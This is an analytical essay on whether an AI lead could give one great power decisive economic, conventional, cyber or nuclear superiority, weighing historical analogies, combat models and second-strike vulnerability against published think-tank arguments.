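In *The Long Twentieth Century* (1994), the sociologist Giovanni Arrighi observed that leading powers turn to finance as their profits from trade and industry fall, and that they eventually lend to their successors. Dutch investors bought British government debt in the eighteenth century. By 1914 British investors held about £4 billion abroad, roughly a fifth of it in the United States. The United States, however, has for decades borrowed from Japan and China, the two countries most often expected to overtake it. Arrighi himself treated this as a departure from the earlier pattern.

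Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is the most direct challenge to the leading-sector view, which IMF (2024) credits Kennedy and other historians with popularising. Ding thinks a country rises when it adopts a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, across its whole economy faster than others do, and that who invented the technology matters much less. Adoption is slow because many ordinary engineers have to learn to use the technology and adapt it to each industry. Britain had such engineers in the first industrial revolution. In the second, Germany had the best chemists and led the world in synthetic dyes, but the United States was better at spreading machine tools and basic chemical processes through many industries, and its productivity grew faster.

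*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a scholarly roundtable on this argument. Drezner found Ding persuasive about the past but of limited use for the future, since nobody can tell in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. The theory also leaves little room for politics. If a technology takes decades to raise productivity, the contest between two powers may be settled long before their governments notice it, and even an excellent foreign policy could do little to change the result.

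Ding's account seems the best guide to the economic side of these transitions. Electric motors took almost fifty years to transform American factories, and the gains went to the country that rebuilt its factories around them. If AI follows the same pattern, a three-month lead in models would matter much less than how quickly hospitals, arms makers and government offices learn to use them. Ding judged the United States better placed than China to adopt AI quickly, because more of its companies have staff with the necessary computing skills.

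AI could break this pattern. Adoption was slow in the past because countries had to train large numbers of people. In the roundtable, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen asked whether AI is different because it replaces workers so quickly and might drive its own spread. An AI that could do the work of engineers would remove the shortage of engineers that Ding's theory depends on. Some delays would remain, because someone would still have to build the factories and persuade officials to change their procedures. And if AI made adoption easy for everyone, the leader might move faster without widening its lead over its rivals by much.

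### Technological strength without hegemony

Japan in the 1980s is a difficult case for the leading-sector theory. Japanese companies led in consumer electronics, and by 1988 they made about half of the world's semiconductors. Many Americans expected Japan to become the world's leading economy. By Ding's account, Japan fell short because American businesses adopted computers more widely and quickly, which led to the American productivity boom of the 1990s.

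Japan also had about half as many people as the United States and relied on American forces for its defence, so it was poorly placed to resist when Washington pressed it to limit its chip exports in 1986. David Kang, also writing in the roundtable, argues that Japan was never likely to catch up, but that China is likely to. The Japanese case therefore counts against the idea that leading industries are enough to make a hegemon, but it does not establish that slow adoption held Japan back.

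The Soviet Union, by contrast, had first-rate weapons and a weak civilian economy. It launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first person in space in 1961. Soviet engineers also helped pioneer continuous casting, a cheaper way to make steel. But in the late 1980s Soviet mills used it for only about a sixth of their output, while Japanese mills used it for more than nine tenths. Ding's theory explains this failure well. The Soviet economy was probably never much more than 40 percent as large as the American one.

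Despite this, the Soviet Union dominated Eastern Europe for more than forty years, mainly with tanks and troops. A state can evidently control its neighbours without leading the world economy if it has the forces and the will. Wei and Solingen argue, conversely, that the countries best at adopting new technology do not always become hegemons. Finland, for example, took up computers and mobile phones very quickly but never had a chance of leading the world.

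### The cost of staying ahead

In October 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford researcher Lisa Klaassen and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* about the "AI empires" of the United States and China. They argue that empires tend to fall because the cost of defending what they hold exhausts them, and seldom because a challenger beats them. The essay, which appeared in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), concludes that the outcome may depend on who can afford the AI race rather than on who reaches AGI first.

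A new technology can erode the lead of the country that introduces it. The battleship *Dreadnought*, which Britain launched in 1906, was so much better than earlier battleships that it made the rest of the British fleet obsolete, and Germany could start again on nearly equal terms. Britain almost doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914, just as a new government was promising old-age pensions. An AI leader might face a similar setback if one advance in training methods made its older data centres much less valuable.

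Britain won the naval race with Germany. In August 1914 it had about 50% more dreadnoughts than Germany, which had by then shifted spending towards its army. This supports the essay's point that finance matters, but weakens the suggestion that the dreadnought ended Britain's naval lead. Fighting two world wars ruined Britain's finances.

The essay also describes a trilemma in which a great power can have only two of three things: technological leadership, worldwide military commitments, and generous welfare at home. According to 虎嗅网, the United States spent about $881 billion on interest in 2024, slightly more than it spent on defence. Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026) highlights the essay's claim that empires once took centuries to expand, overreach and fall apart, but now do so at the speed of machines. The evidence for this acceleration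 is thin. AI models improve quickly, but public debts, alliances and power grids still change over years or decades.

The economics commentator Andrew Watt objects that debt is not a crushing burden for a state that issues the currency it owes. Britain after 1945, by contrast, badly needed dollars and could not print them. The United States is probably limited more by resources such as electricity, chips and skilled workers, which it cannot create by borrowing. In an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), Ferguson wrote that the only constraints on the AI races were "financial and physical". According to the essay, the United States is constrained by an ageing power grid and China by a lack of the most advanced chips.

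### Conquest across a wide gap

The Dutch Republic, Britain and the United States competed with states that had similar weapons and could copy new ones. Some people who expect AI to bring domination imagine a much less equal contest. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that the only country with superintelligence might be as overwhelming to its rivals as "the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs." They reason that superintelligence would speed up all later military innovation.

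Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses. The Spaniards had steel swords, armour, crossbows and some guns, against clubs and spears edged with volcanic glass. These weapons gave the Spaniards a great advantage in the field, but in June 1520 the Aztecs drove them out of the capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of them.

Smallpox reached the city that autumn. The Aztecs had no immunity, and the disease killed a large part of the population, including the new ruler, Cuitláhuac. When Cortés besieged Tenochtitlan in 1521, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, above all from Tlaxcala, a state that the Aztecs had fought for generations. The allies supplied most of the soldiers, the porters and the food, and without them the Spaniards would almost certainly have lost.

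In a 2020 essay on Cortés and two other conquerors, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo drew the more worrying lesson that small forces had repeatedly taken over large regions even though their advantages were far from total. One of the three, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515 with at most a few thousand men. Disease did not help him, because people around the Indian Ocean already lived with the same illnesses as Europeans. However, his conquests were ports, and the Portuguese never controlled the major inland states.

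The First Opium War, from 1839 to 1842, is a clearer test of what technology can do by itself. By Bairoch's estimates, China manufactured about three times as much as Britain in 1830, and its army nominally had several hundred thousand men. Britain fought with perhaps 20,000 soldiers and sailors at most, many of them from India. Its iron steamship *Nemesis* could travel up shallow rivers against wind and current, and the fleet's guns destroyed one fort after another. In July 1842 British forces took Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal meets the Yangtze, which let them block grain shipments to Beijing. The emperor agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars, open five ports and give up Hong Kong. Fewer than a hundred British troops had died in battle, though disease killed many more.

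A lead of about sixty years in industry therefore let a small country coerce a huge one using very few resources. But the Qing dynasty governed China for another seventy years, and Britain needed a second war to get further concessions. On the scale from influence to permanent control, Britain could coerce China on particular demands but did not rule it.

An AI leader could find allies against its rival, as the Spaniards did in the Tlaxcalans. Many states fear China or resent the United States, and might help the other in return for AI services or protection. The closest equivalent to smallpox would be something that disabled the rival from within, such as a cyberattack on its power grid and military networks. Such an attack would have to be deliberate, whereas the Spaniards did not need to plan the epidemic and had no idea how it worked.

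The greatest difference is that the Aztecs were isolated: they had never seen a horse or a gun, and had two years to adapt. China and the United States constantly copy and spy on each other. Their AI models are a few months apart, so the two countries look much more like Britain and Germany in 1906 than like Spain and Mexico in 1519. The conquistador comparison starts to fit only if an intelligence explosion turns those months into the equivalent of decades or centuries of military progress, and the leader can build the resulting weapons before the rival catches up. Even then, the leader would face a rival with enough nuclear weapons to destroy its cities, whereas the Aztecs had no way to strike Spain.

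## From an AI lead to superior conventional and cyber forces

Short of nuclear war, a country could use a lead in AI to gain military superiority by improving its weapons and targeting, building weapons far more cheaply and in far larger numbers, or finding ways into an enemy's computer networks.

Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness relies on all three and takes the 1991 Gulf War as its model. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to prepare its defenses. The American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers, but its equipment was 20 to 30 years more advanced, including guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

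Aschenbrenner predicts such rapid military progress that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. In his forecast, robot factories would also produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. If the intelligence explosion were fast enough, a lead of months might be decisive, because superhuman hacking could shut down a rival's forces before the factories were ready.

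The Gulf War casualty figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The coalition bombed the Iraqis for more than five weeks before the ground war began. The military analyst Stephen Biddle pointed out in 1996 that US Marines in 1960s tanks also had very low losses, and that Iraqi units made basic mistakes, such as failing to dig in their tanks properly or post sentries. Biddle concluded that the new technology was so deadly because the Iraqis were so unskilled. The same technological lead would probably have helped less against a competent army.

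### Numbers against quality

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of combat in 1916 that helps to compare better weapons with more weapons. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives its main result in a few lines. Suppose *R* red units fight *G* green units. Each red unit destroys *r* green units per hour, and each green unit destroys *g* red units per hour. Then

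dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive, green runs out of units first and red wins. A side's fighting strength is therefore its quality times the square of its numbers, so doubling the numbers adds as much strength as quadrupling the quality. Numbers are squared because extra units both fire more shots and give the enemy more targets to get through. In MacKay's example, green's units are three times as effective but red has twice as many, and red wins with half its force intact.

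*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, by Burdette and colleagues at RAND (2026), recommends that the US military use AI to field larger numbers of weapons. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the calculation behind this advice. Germany's Me 262 jet fighter was about nine times as lethal as the American Mustang in 1945, but by Lanchester's law, three times as many Mustangs would have cancelled that advantage. The RAND team thinks a ninefold advantage in lethality is about the most any country can hope for against a capable rival.

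In a modern version, 300 superb autonomous fighters meet 950 simpler drones. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones narrowly win. The drones might also cost less. RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 fighter costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic aircraft similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. If each autonomous fighter cost as much as a J-20 and each drone as much as the robotic aircraft, the drone force would cost about a third less than the fighter force.

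This is a problem for the United States, whose lead is mostly in software and chips. China's manufacturing output is nearly twice as large as America's. If both countries used all of their manufacturing capacity to make weapons, American weapons would have to be about three times as good as China's for the two forces to be evenly matched. By the same law, AI that doubled American weapons production would help as much as AI that made every American weapon four times as good.

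### When the square law fails

Lanchester's law assumes that all the units on both sides can find and shoot at each other at the same time. If the green force in MacKay's example can fight the red force one half at a time, green wins and keeps 58 percent of its units. An AI that planned better, or cut off part of an enemy force from the rest, could therefore beat a larger army even without better weapons.

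The law also fails when forces fire into an area without seeing their targets, as artillery often does. Strength then rises only in proportion to numbers. Something similar happens early in a battle between a small, advanced force and a much larger, less advanced one, because the advanced side has plenty of targets and the larger side cannot use its numbers. This was partly true of the Gulf War, where coalition tank crews could often see and hit Iraqi tanks whose crews could not see them.

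Real battles have fitted the law badly. MacKay notes poor results for Kursk and the Ardennes, two large battles of the Second World War, though the records of such fighting are also poor. One analysis that he cites, covering a range of battles, implies that strength rises with numbers to the power of about 0.7 instead of 2. The choice of exponent makes an enormous difference to how many extra units a country needs to offset better ones:

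| Enemy's advantage in quality | Numbers needed, square law | Numbers needed, linear law | Numbers needed, exponent 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times | 2.7 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 4 times | 7 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 9 times | 23 times |

With an exponent of 0.7, the 950 drones would lose badly. The model also leaves out weather, bad judgment and luck, which *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) gives as reasons real battles are so hard to predict. So the case for mass production is strong when both sides can see each other, and much weaker otherwise.

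AI could make battles fit the square law more or less closely. Better sensors improve the fit by letting an army aim its fire. But ScienceBlog also describes RAND's idea of "fog of war machines", AI systems that coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements timed to gaps in satellite coverage. Combining data from many sensors into one picture belongs to a class of problems, called NP-hard, for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. RAND infers that even a superintelligence could not be sure of seeing through a clever deception. RAND seems right about certainty, but computers often find good approximate answers to NP-hard problems, and those may be enough for an attacker.

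### Attackers, defenders and drones

The political scientist James Fearon expects better surveillance and firepower to help defenders more than attackers. In his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he reasons that an army has to cross ground to take territory, which makes it easier to spot and shoot. Attackers can use the same technology to suppress the defenders' fire, but Fearon sees no reason why it would help them more than it helps defenders.

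Fearon offers this as a guess about a world in which several states have advanced AI. If only one has it, that state may gain whether it attacks or defends. China, for example, might use better targeting to knock out American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Fearon thinks the United States could limit the danger, if it has time, by putting its missiles on submarines, bombers and mobile launchers that are hard to track.

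Two recent wars fit this distinction fairly well. In autumn 2020, Azerbaijan attacked Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh with Turkish and Israeli drones, which the Armenians had few means of shooting down. Analysts who counted wrecks in photographs and videos found that the Armenian side had lost more than 200 tanks, several times as many as Azerbaijan. Azerbaijan won in 44 days. Drones were only part of the reason. Azerbaijan also spent more than three times as much on its military as Armenia did, and its infantry had to take the key town of Shusha on foot.

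In Ukraine, both sides have huge numbers of drones, and attackers have struggled. Ukraine built well over a million drones in 2024, and Russia captured less than 1 percent of the country that year despite very heavy losses. After a visit, Scharre (2024) reported in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that people still flew most of the drones remotely, so each side tried to jam the other's radio links.

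AI can steer a drone over the last stretch of its flight after it loses its link to the operator. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS estimated in 2025 that this kind of autonomy raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* gives a similar hit rate, above 80 percent, for Ukraine's low-cost precision weapons. Going from 15 to 75 percent makes each drone five times as effective, which by the square law is equivalent to having 2.2 times as many drones. The software behind this large gain is fairly simple, so an enemy can copy it quickly. Neither war involved anything close to AGI, so we can't infer from them what a much larger gap in AI would do.

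Fearon's argument also matters less if the leader does not want territory. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days and made it withdraw from Kosovo without a ground invasion. An AI leader with control of the air could presumably do the same to other small states.

### Breaking into an enemy's networks

Hacking is the fastest of the three routes because it needs no new factories. In 2026, defenders used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, which is the best evidence so far that AI can find software flaws on a scale that matters to armies.

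AI has also started to find weaknesses in cryptography. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), a study OpenAI staff published in February, lists threats to encryption among the advances that could upset deterrence. In July Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

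In November an internal Claude model found a new quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind such systems, though a panel of cryptographers judged that it does not break the current US standards. No one had deployed HAWK, so the attack exposed no secrets. But a government that found a similar flaw in a system its rival used could keep the flaw secret and read the rival's messages.

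Disabling an army is much harder than finding flaws in public software. The attacker has to reach closed military networks, some not connected to the internet, and the victim can repair the damage or switch to other equipment. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some the Ukrainian military relied on. Ukraine began using Starlink terminals within days, and the invasion failed to take Kyiv.

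A cyberattack therefore gives the attacker a brief advantage, and conventional forces must be ready to exploit it. Fearon agrees that a state could fight far more effectively, at least for a while, if AI let it clear its own networks of intruders and disable the enemy's command systems and sensors at the same time. If both sides could hack each other, neither would trust its own systems in a complex operation, which might make both a little less willing to start a war.

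The advantage could also shrink. RAND's team thinks AI may eventually favour cyber defence by writing code with fewer flaws, though the AI systems that guard a network would themselves become targets.

### From invention to a working force

Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm has no effect until someone builds the factories, makes the drones and trains people to use them. Fearon expects these delays to continue under AGI, and thinks AGI's greatest military effect may be to make one country's arms industry far more efficient than any other's. Even that advantage would give the country little power to take over a nuclear-armed state such as North Korea.

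The United States does not look ready to increase arms production suddenly. National Defense University's *Aerial Mass for Strategic Competition* (2022) calls a Second World War-style increase in aircraft production "highly unlikely" because of limits in tools, technology, training and policy. Earlier advances in manufacturing did not make military aircraft cheaper. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* quotes Dov Zakheim, a former Pentagon comptroller, who was puzzled in 2004 that computer-aided design and manufacturing had not at least kept costs from rising. CSIS blames mergers among suppliers, contracts that cover a company's costs however high they are, and the way the Pentagon sets its requirements. AI would not automatically fix any of these. The US Air Force now plans to buy thousands of cheaper autonomous aircraft, partly to escape rising aircraft costs.

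Aschenbrenner replies that robots would build factories that build more robots. How much this helps depends on how fast output doubles. Going from a million drones a year, which is fewer than Ukraine made in 2024, to a billion takes ten doublings. American military aircraft production doubled about once a year between 1940 and 1944, from roughly 6,000 aircraft to 96,000. At that pace, reaching a billion drones a year would take ten years. If robot factories could double their output every three months, it would take two and a half years. Aschenbrenner forecasts that the whole economy will grow by tens of percent a year. At 30 percent, ten doublings would take 26 years, though a government could expand one industry much faster than the rest. At any of these rates, a country with a lead of a few months would have to stay ahead for years before it produced billions of drones.

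Armies also have to learn to use what the factories make. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has worked on new weapons at the Pentagon, argued in a 2010 book that military innovations spread more slowly when they cost a lot or force armed forces to reorganise. Britain built the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by 1941 the Japanese and American navies were better at using carriers. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which improve many weapons but are not weapons themselves. If that comparison is right, armies may have to reorganise as thoroughly as factories did for electric motors.

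Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that soldiers tend to trust a new technology too much at first and too little after it disappoints them. The paper's example is the submarine, which Robert Fulton offered to the British Admiralty about a century before Germany used it effectively in the First World War. Most of that delay was probably technical, since early submarines lacked good engines, batteries and torpedoes. AI could shorten technical delays, but it would do less to reduce distrust.

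OpenAI's study offers similar evidence. Pruet and colleagues interviewed 18 people, most of them current or former senior officials, military officers or heads of research institutions. The interviewees often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared an army that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. OpenAI sells AI to governments and gains if they believe AI is vital to their security, which makes its admission that there are "very few measurements" of AI's effect on science more credible.

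Autonomous weapons could remove part of the problem. Robotic aircraft need no pilot training, and a military can store them for years and update the whole fleet's software at once. War also speeds up adoption, as Ukraine's drone production shows. But officers would still have to rewrite their plans, and legislatures would have to pay for the new force and retire the old one. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs while the US government is slow to use them, and that China might get the technology later but adopt it faster.

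## Whether AI could remove a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons

Better drones and a more productive arms industry would not protect the leading country's cities. A rival losing on the battlefield can still threaten to destroy them if it has second-strike capability, meaning enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon again uses North Korea as an example. It has 7 percent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, and without nuclear weapons or a strong ally it would be almost helpless against a great power.

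Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that by the mid-2030s a large lead in AI could remove a rival's ability to retaliate. Fearon thinks that is very unlikely. Much of their disagreement is about facts that people can at least partly check, such as what interceptors cost and how quickly a frightened government can build decoys.

### What an attacker would have to defeat

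Nuclear states spread their weapons across several kinds of forces, so that an attacker has to solve several different problems at once.

| Force | What protects it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missiles in silos | Thick concrete and steel, and the ability to fire within minutes | Everyone knows where the silos are |
| Missiles on trucks | Movement and concealment | In peacetime most of the trucks sit in known garrisons |
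| Submarines | A huge, noisy and opaque ocean | Only some are at sea at any time, and they are hard to contact |
| Bombers | They can take off on warning, and leaders can recall them | They are slow, and their airfields are known |
| Command networks | Deep bunkers, airborne command posts and many duplicate links | They rely partly on satellites and computers |

The United States can launch nuclear weapons from silos, submarines and bombers, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, which American governments have avoided because voters would object to nuclear weapons on the highway.

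Speaking to 80,000 Hours in March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker can destroy the weapons before launch, disable the command networks so that the order to fire never arrives, or build missile defences that stop whatever the victim launches. A serious attacker would probably combine all three, because every weapon it destroys on the ground is one fewer to intercept.

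### Why 99 percent is not enough

Suppose a country has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. The attacker is more likely than not to face retaliation from at least one launcher. Larger arsenals make the problem much worse:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 100 | Chance of destroying all 300 |
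| --- | --- | --- |
| 95 percent | 0.6 percent | Practically zero |
| 99 percent | 37 percent | 5 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 90 percent | 74 percent |
| 99.99 percent | 99 percent | 97 percent |

An attacker that misses one launcher can miss a large part of the arsenal, since a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

In a real attack, failures would be correlated, because a bug in the tracking software, or a decoy that fools it, might affect every submarine in the same way. This makes complete success more likely and failure far more destructive. In the extreme case, there is a 99 percent chance that the whole attack works and a 1 percent chance that none of it does. The attacker's chance of destroying any particular launcher is still 99 percent, but its chance of destroying all 100 is now also 99 percent, compared with 37 percent if failures were independent.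 In the remaining 1 percent of cases, it faces the entire arsenal.

That might tempt a reckless leader who knew the odds, but any figure like 99 percent would be a guess. A country can test missiles against mock silos and practise following submarines, but it cannot rehearse the whole attack. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could estimate the probability of success for thousands of uncertain steps that no one has tried together. Simulations help less than they seem to, because they rest on the planners' assumptions and would leave out any decoy the planners had overlooked.

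### Destroying the weapons first

The best evidence that disarming strikes are getting easier has little to do with AI. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that technology was making it harder for countries to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the Belfer Center's summary of their article, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017.

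If each warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying a silo and failures are independent, two warheads would destroy it 99 percent of the time and three would do so 99.9 percent of the time. Against 200 silos, the chance of destroying every one is 13 percent with two warheads each and 82 percent with three. Cold War planners could not send three warheads at each silo because the first explosions might destroy the warheads arriving behind them. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, writes that better accuracy has greatly reduced this problem.

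More accurate missiles can also carry smaller warheads. The distance at which an explosion destroys a silo grows with the cube root of its power, so a missile that lands twice as close needs only an eighth of the power. According to Press, American missiles have roughly halved their average miss twice since 1985, so they need only about 1/64 of the power. Small warheads that explode in the air create little fallout. Pimpale thinks a future strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make leaders more willing to order it. This estimate looks optimistic because it leaves out any retaliation, and because some of the most important command posts are in or near capital cities.

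The physicists Carr and MacDonald replied to Lieber and Press that many technologies are improving, but that this does not prove a dramatically new era has begun. The figures for silos still seem hard to dismiss, but they do not depend on a lead in AI. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons*, Lieber and Press noted that the technology behind this accuracy was within reach of Russia, China and Pakistan. AI would matter more against mobile weapons.

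Trucks are probably the easier of the mobile targets. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition struggled badly to find Iraq's mobile missiles. The United States now has much better radar satellites and drones. They collect more data than human analysts can look at, but AI is good at spotting patterns in such data. An attacker can bombard the whole area where a truck might be, so AI would not have to find its exact location. If AI narrows the search from a province to a valley, the attacker needs far fewer warheads.

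The defender's countermeasures are cheap and don't require AI as good as the attacker's. MacDonald has since described several of them, including dummy trucks and netting over roads. If a country builds nine convincing dummies for every real launcher, the attacker has ten times as many targets. In a crisis, the defender could also shoot down some of the satellites and move its launchers through the gaps in coverage.

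Submarines are much harder to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, and sonar has to pick out very quiet machinery from the noise of waves, animals and ships. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither crew had detected the other. Pimpale expects cheap satellites to look for the faint traces that submarines leave on the surface, and underwater drones to follow each submarine that a satellite finds. AI would combine their data.

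Winter-Levy thinks finding submarines with drones would take an enormous number of them, and most have limited endurance and communication range. Many would have to work close to Russia and China, where those countries could destroy them. The defender could also play recordings of its submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who examined many of these moves and countermoves and expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that countries worried about transparent oceans could put their submarines in lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

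The Cold War gives some reason to doubt Stefanick's forecast. At times, the US Navy followed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Soviet submarines were noisy, and many had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Press writes that the Soviet Union often did not know the state of the naval balance, and calls submarines "fail-deadly" because the safest part of an arsenal can become the most vulnerable without any visible sign. The United States still could not have disarmed the Soviet Union, which also had well over a thousand missiles on land. But a country with few submarines could lose its ability to retaliate from the sea before it noticed, and Britain has no other nuclear weapons.

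### Deception and the limits of computing

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, doubts that better sensors and computers can ever make a disarming strike reliable. He makes his case in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), and Lin (2025) explains it clearly in *More Data Is Not the Answer*. One of his two reasons is that data can be wrong, and an enemy can plant false data on purpose. Analysts need some theory about which reports to ignore, and they cannot get it from more reports of the same doubtful quality.

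The other reason is that the computing required can grow faster than the amount of data. If sensors pick up 50 objects, each of which could be a submarine or a decoy, there are 2^50 ways to label them, or about a million billion. Further readings rule out many of these, but the computer also has to reconcile each new reading with all the others. RAND's later work on the fog of war in conventional battles relies on the same argument.

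Lin points out that these results apply to the worst cases, and that real battles may pose easier problems. An approximate answer may be enough in a conventional battle, where a general who finds 95 percent of the enemy's tanks will probably win. It is much less useful against a nuclear arsenal, because the missing 5 percent might include a submarine. Even so, the computing argument seems the weaker of the two. If a rival has only a handful of submarines at sea and the attacker has followed each one since it left port, finding them may not require solving a hard computing problem.

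Deception seems a more lasting problem for the attacker. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, suggested early on that AI was favouring misdirection over the complete picture that American planners had wanted for decades. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* gives the example of underwater drones that adjust their sound to imitate a missile submarine. Lin notes that the defender can also test its tricks against its own forces and keep the ones that work, while the attacker has to guess what it will face.

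### Stopping the order to fire

Cyberattacks look like the most plausible way for AI to affect command networks, given how many software flaws Claude Mythos Preview found in 2026. The American network has more than 150 systems, including early-warning satellites, radars and airborne command posts. Some certainly contain flaws that an AI could find.

Using those flaws to disarm a rival would be much harder. Nuclear states use different software and radio frequencies for different communication links, and keep some equipment off computer networks. Fearon suggests going further by making encrypted messages also depend on printed tables of random codes. An intruder would have to stay inside the networks undetected for a long time, and discovery could start a war. The intruder also could not test its malware on the real target.

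Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander would open if they concluded that an attack had destroyed the country. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system that passes launch authority to lower-ranking officers if an attack silences the leadership.

A delay could still help an attacker. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* considers a surprise attack in peacetime, when missile trucks are in their garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea. Missiles fired from near the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a response. Confusing those leaders for a few more minutes would help the attacker destroy missiles in their silos before they could be launched. It would not stop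 a submarine whose commander had orders to wait, listen and then retaliate.

### The price of an interceptor

Pimpale's plan depends on missile defence, because even a very good first strike would probably miss some of the rival's weapons. Current defences are nowhere near adequate. By Pimpale's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each incoming warhead would stop it about 96 percent of the time. At that rate, the United States could engage only 11 warheads, and it would have a 63 percent chance of stopping all of them if there were no decoys.

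Missile defence also has a discouraging record. *Defending the United States* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2022) describes a series of unreliable interceptor designs, cancelled programmes and large cost increases. In 2021 the Deep Cuts Commission concluded that in more than six decades neither superpower had come close to a defence that could cancel out the other's missiles, even in combination with a first strike.

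Pimpale thinks the main obstacle has been cost, and measures it with the cost-exchange ratio, which is the cost of neutralising an extra enemy weapon divided by the cost of that weapon. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender loses any arms race because it must spend ten dollars for every dollar the attacker spends. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, the AI leader could counter each new missile for a tenth of its price.

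Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, to show that such savings are possible. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales take another 21 to 22 percent. Most of this is office work that AI might do. Parts could also get cheaper. The components of a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, may cost only a few thousand dollars, but the finished device can cost more than $100,000 because a small number of buyers share the cost of design and testing.

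These figures support a large saving, but not the hundredfold saving in the example. If AI did all the research and administration for free, the two companies would still have 31 to 51 percent of their costs, a reduction by a factor of two or three. Pimpale expects AI to cut military costs by about a factor of ten, which would bring a $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, rather than the example's $100,000. Mass production and cheaper parts might close some of that gap, but the rival could also use AI to make its missiles cheaper, even if its AI were a year or two behind.

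A one-for-one comparison also makes space-based interceptors look better than they are, because they circle the Earth and most are out of position when a missile takes off. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. At $100,000 each, they would cost more than $160 million. Other interceptors would be in position for missiles launched at other times and places, but a rival could fire many missiles from one area at once. The constellation of about 100,000 interceptors that Pimpale imagines could stop roughly 60 such missiles in a single salvo. That might be enough to stop what was left of a mostly destroyed arsenal, but not everything Russia or China could launch.

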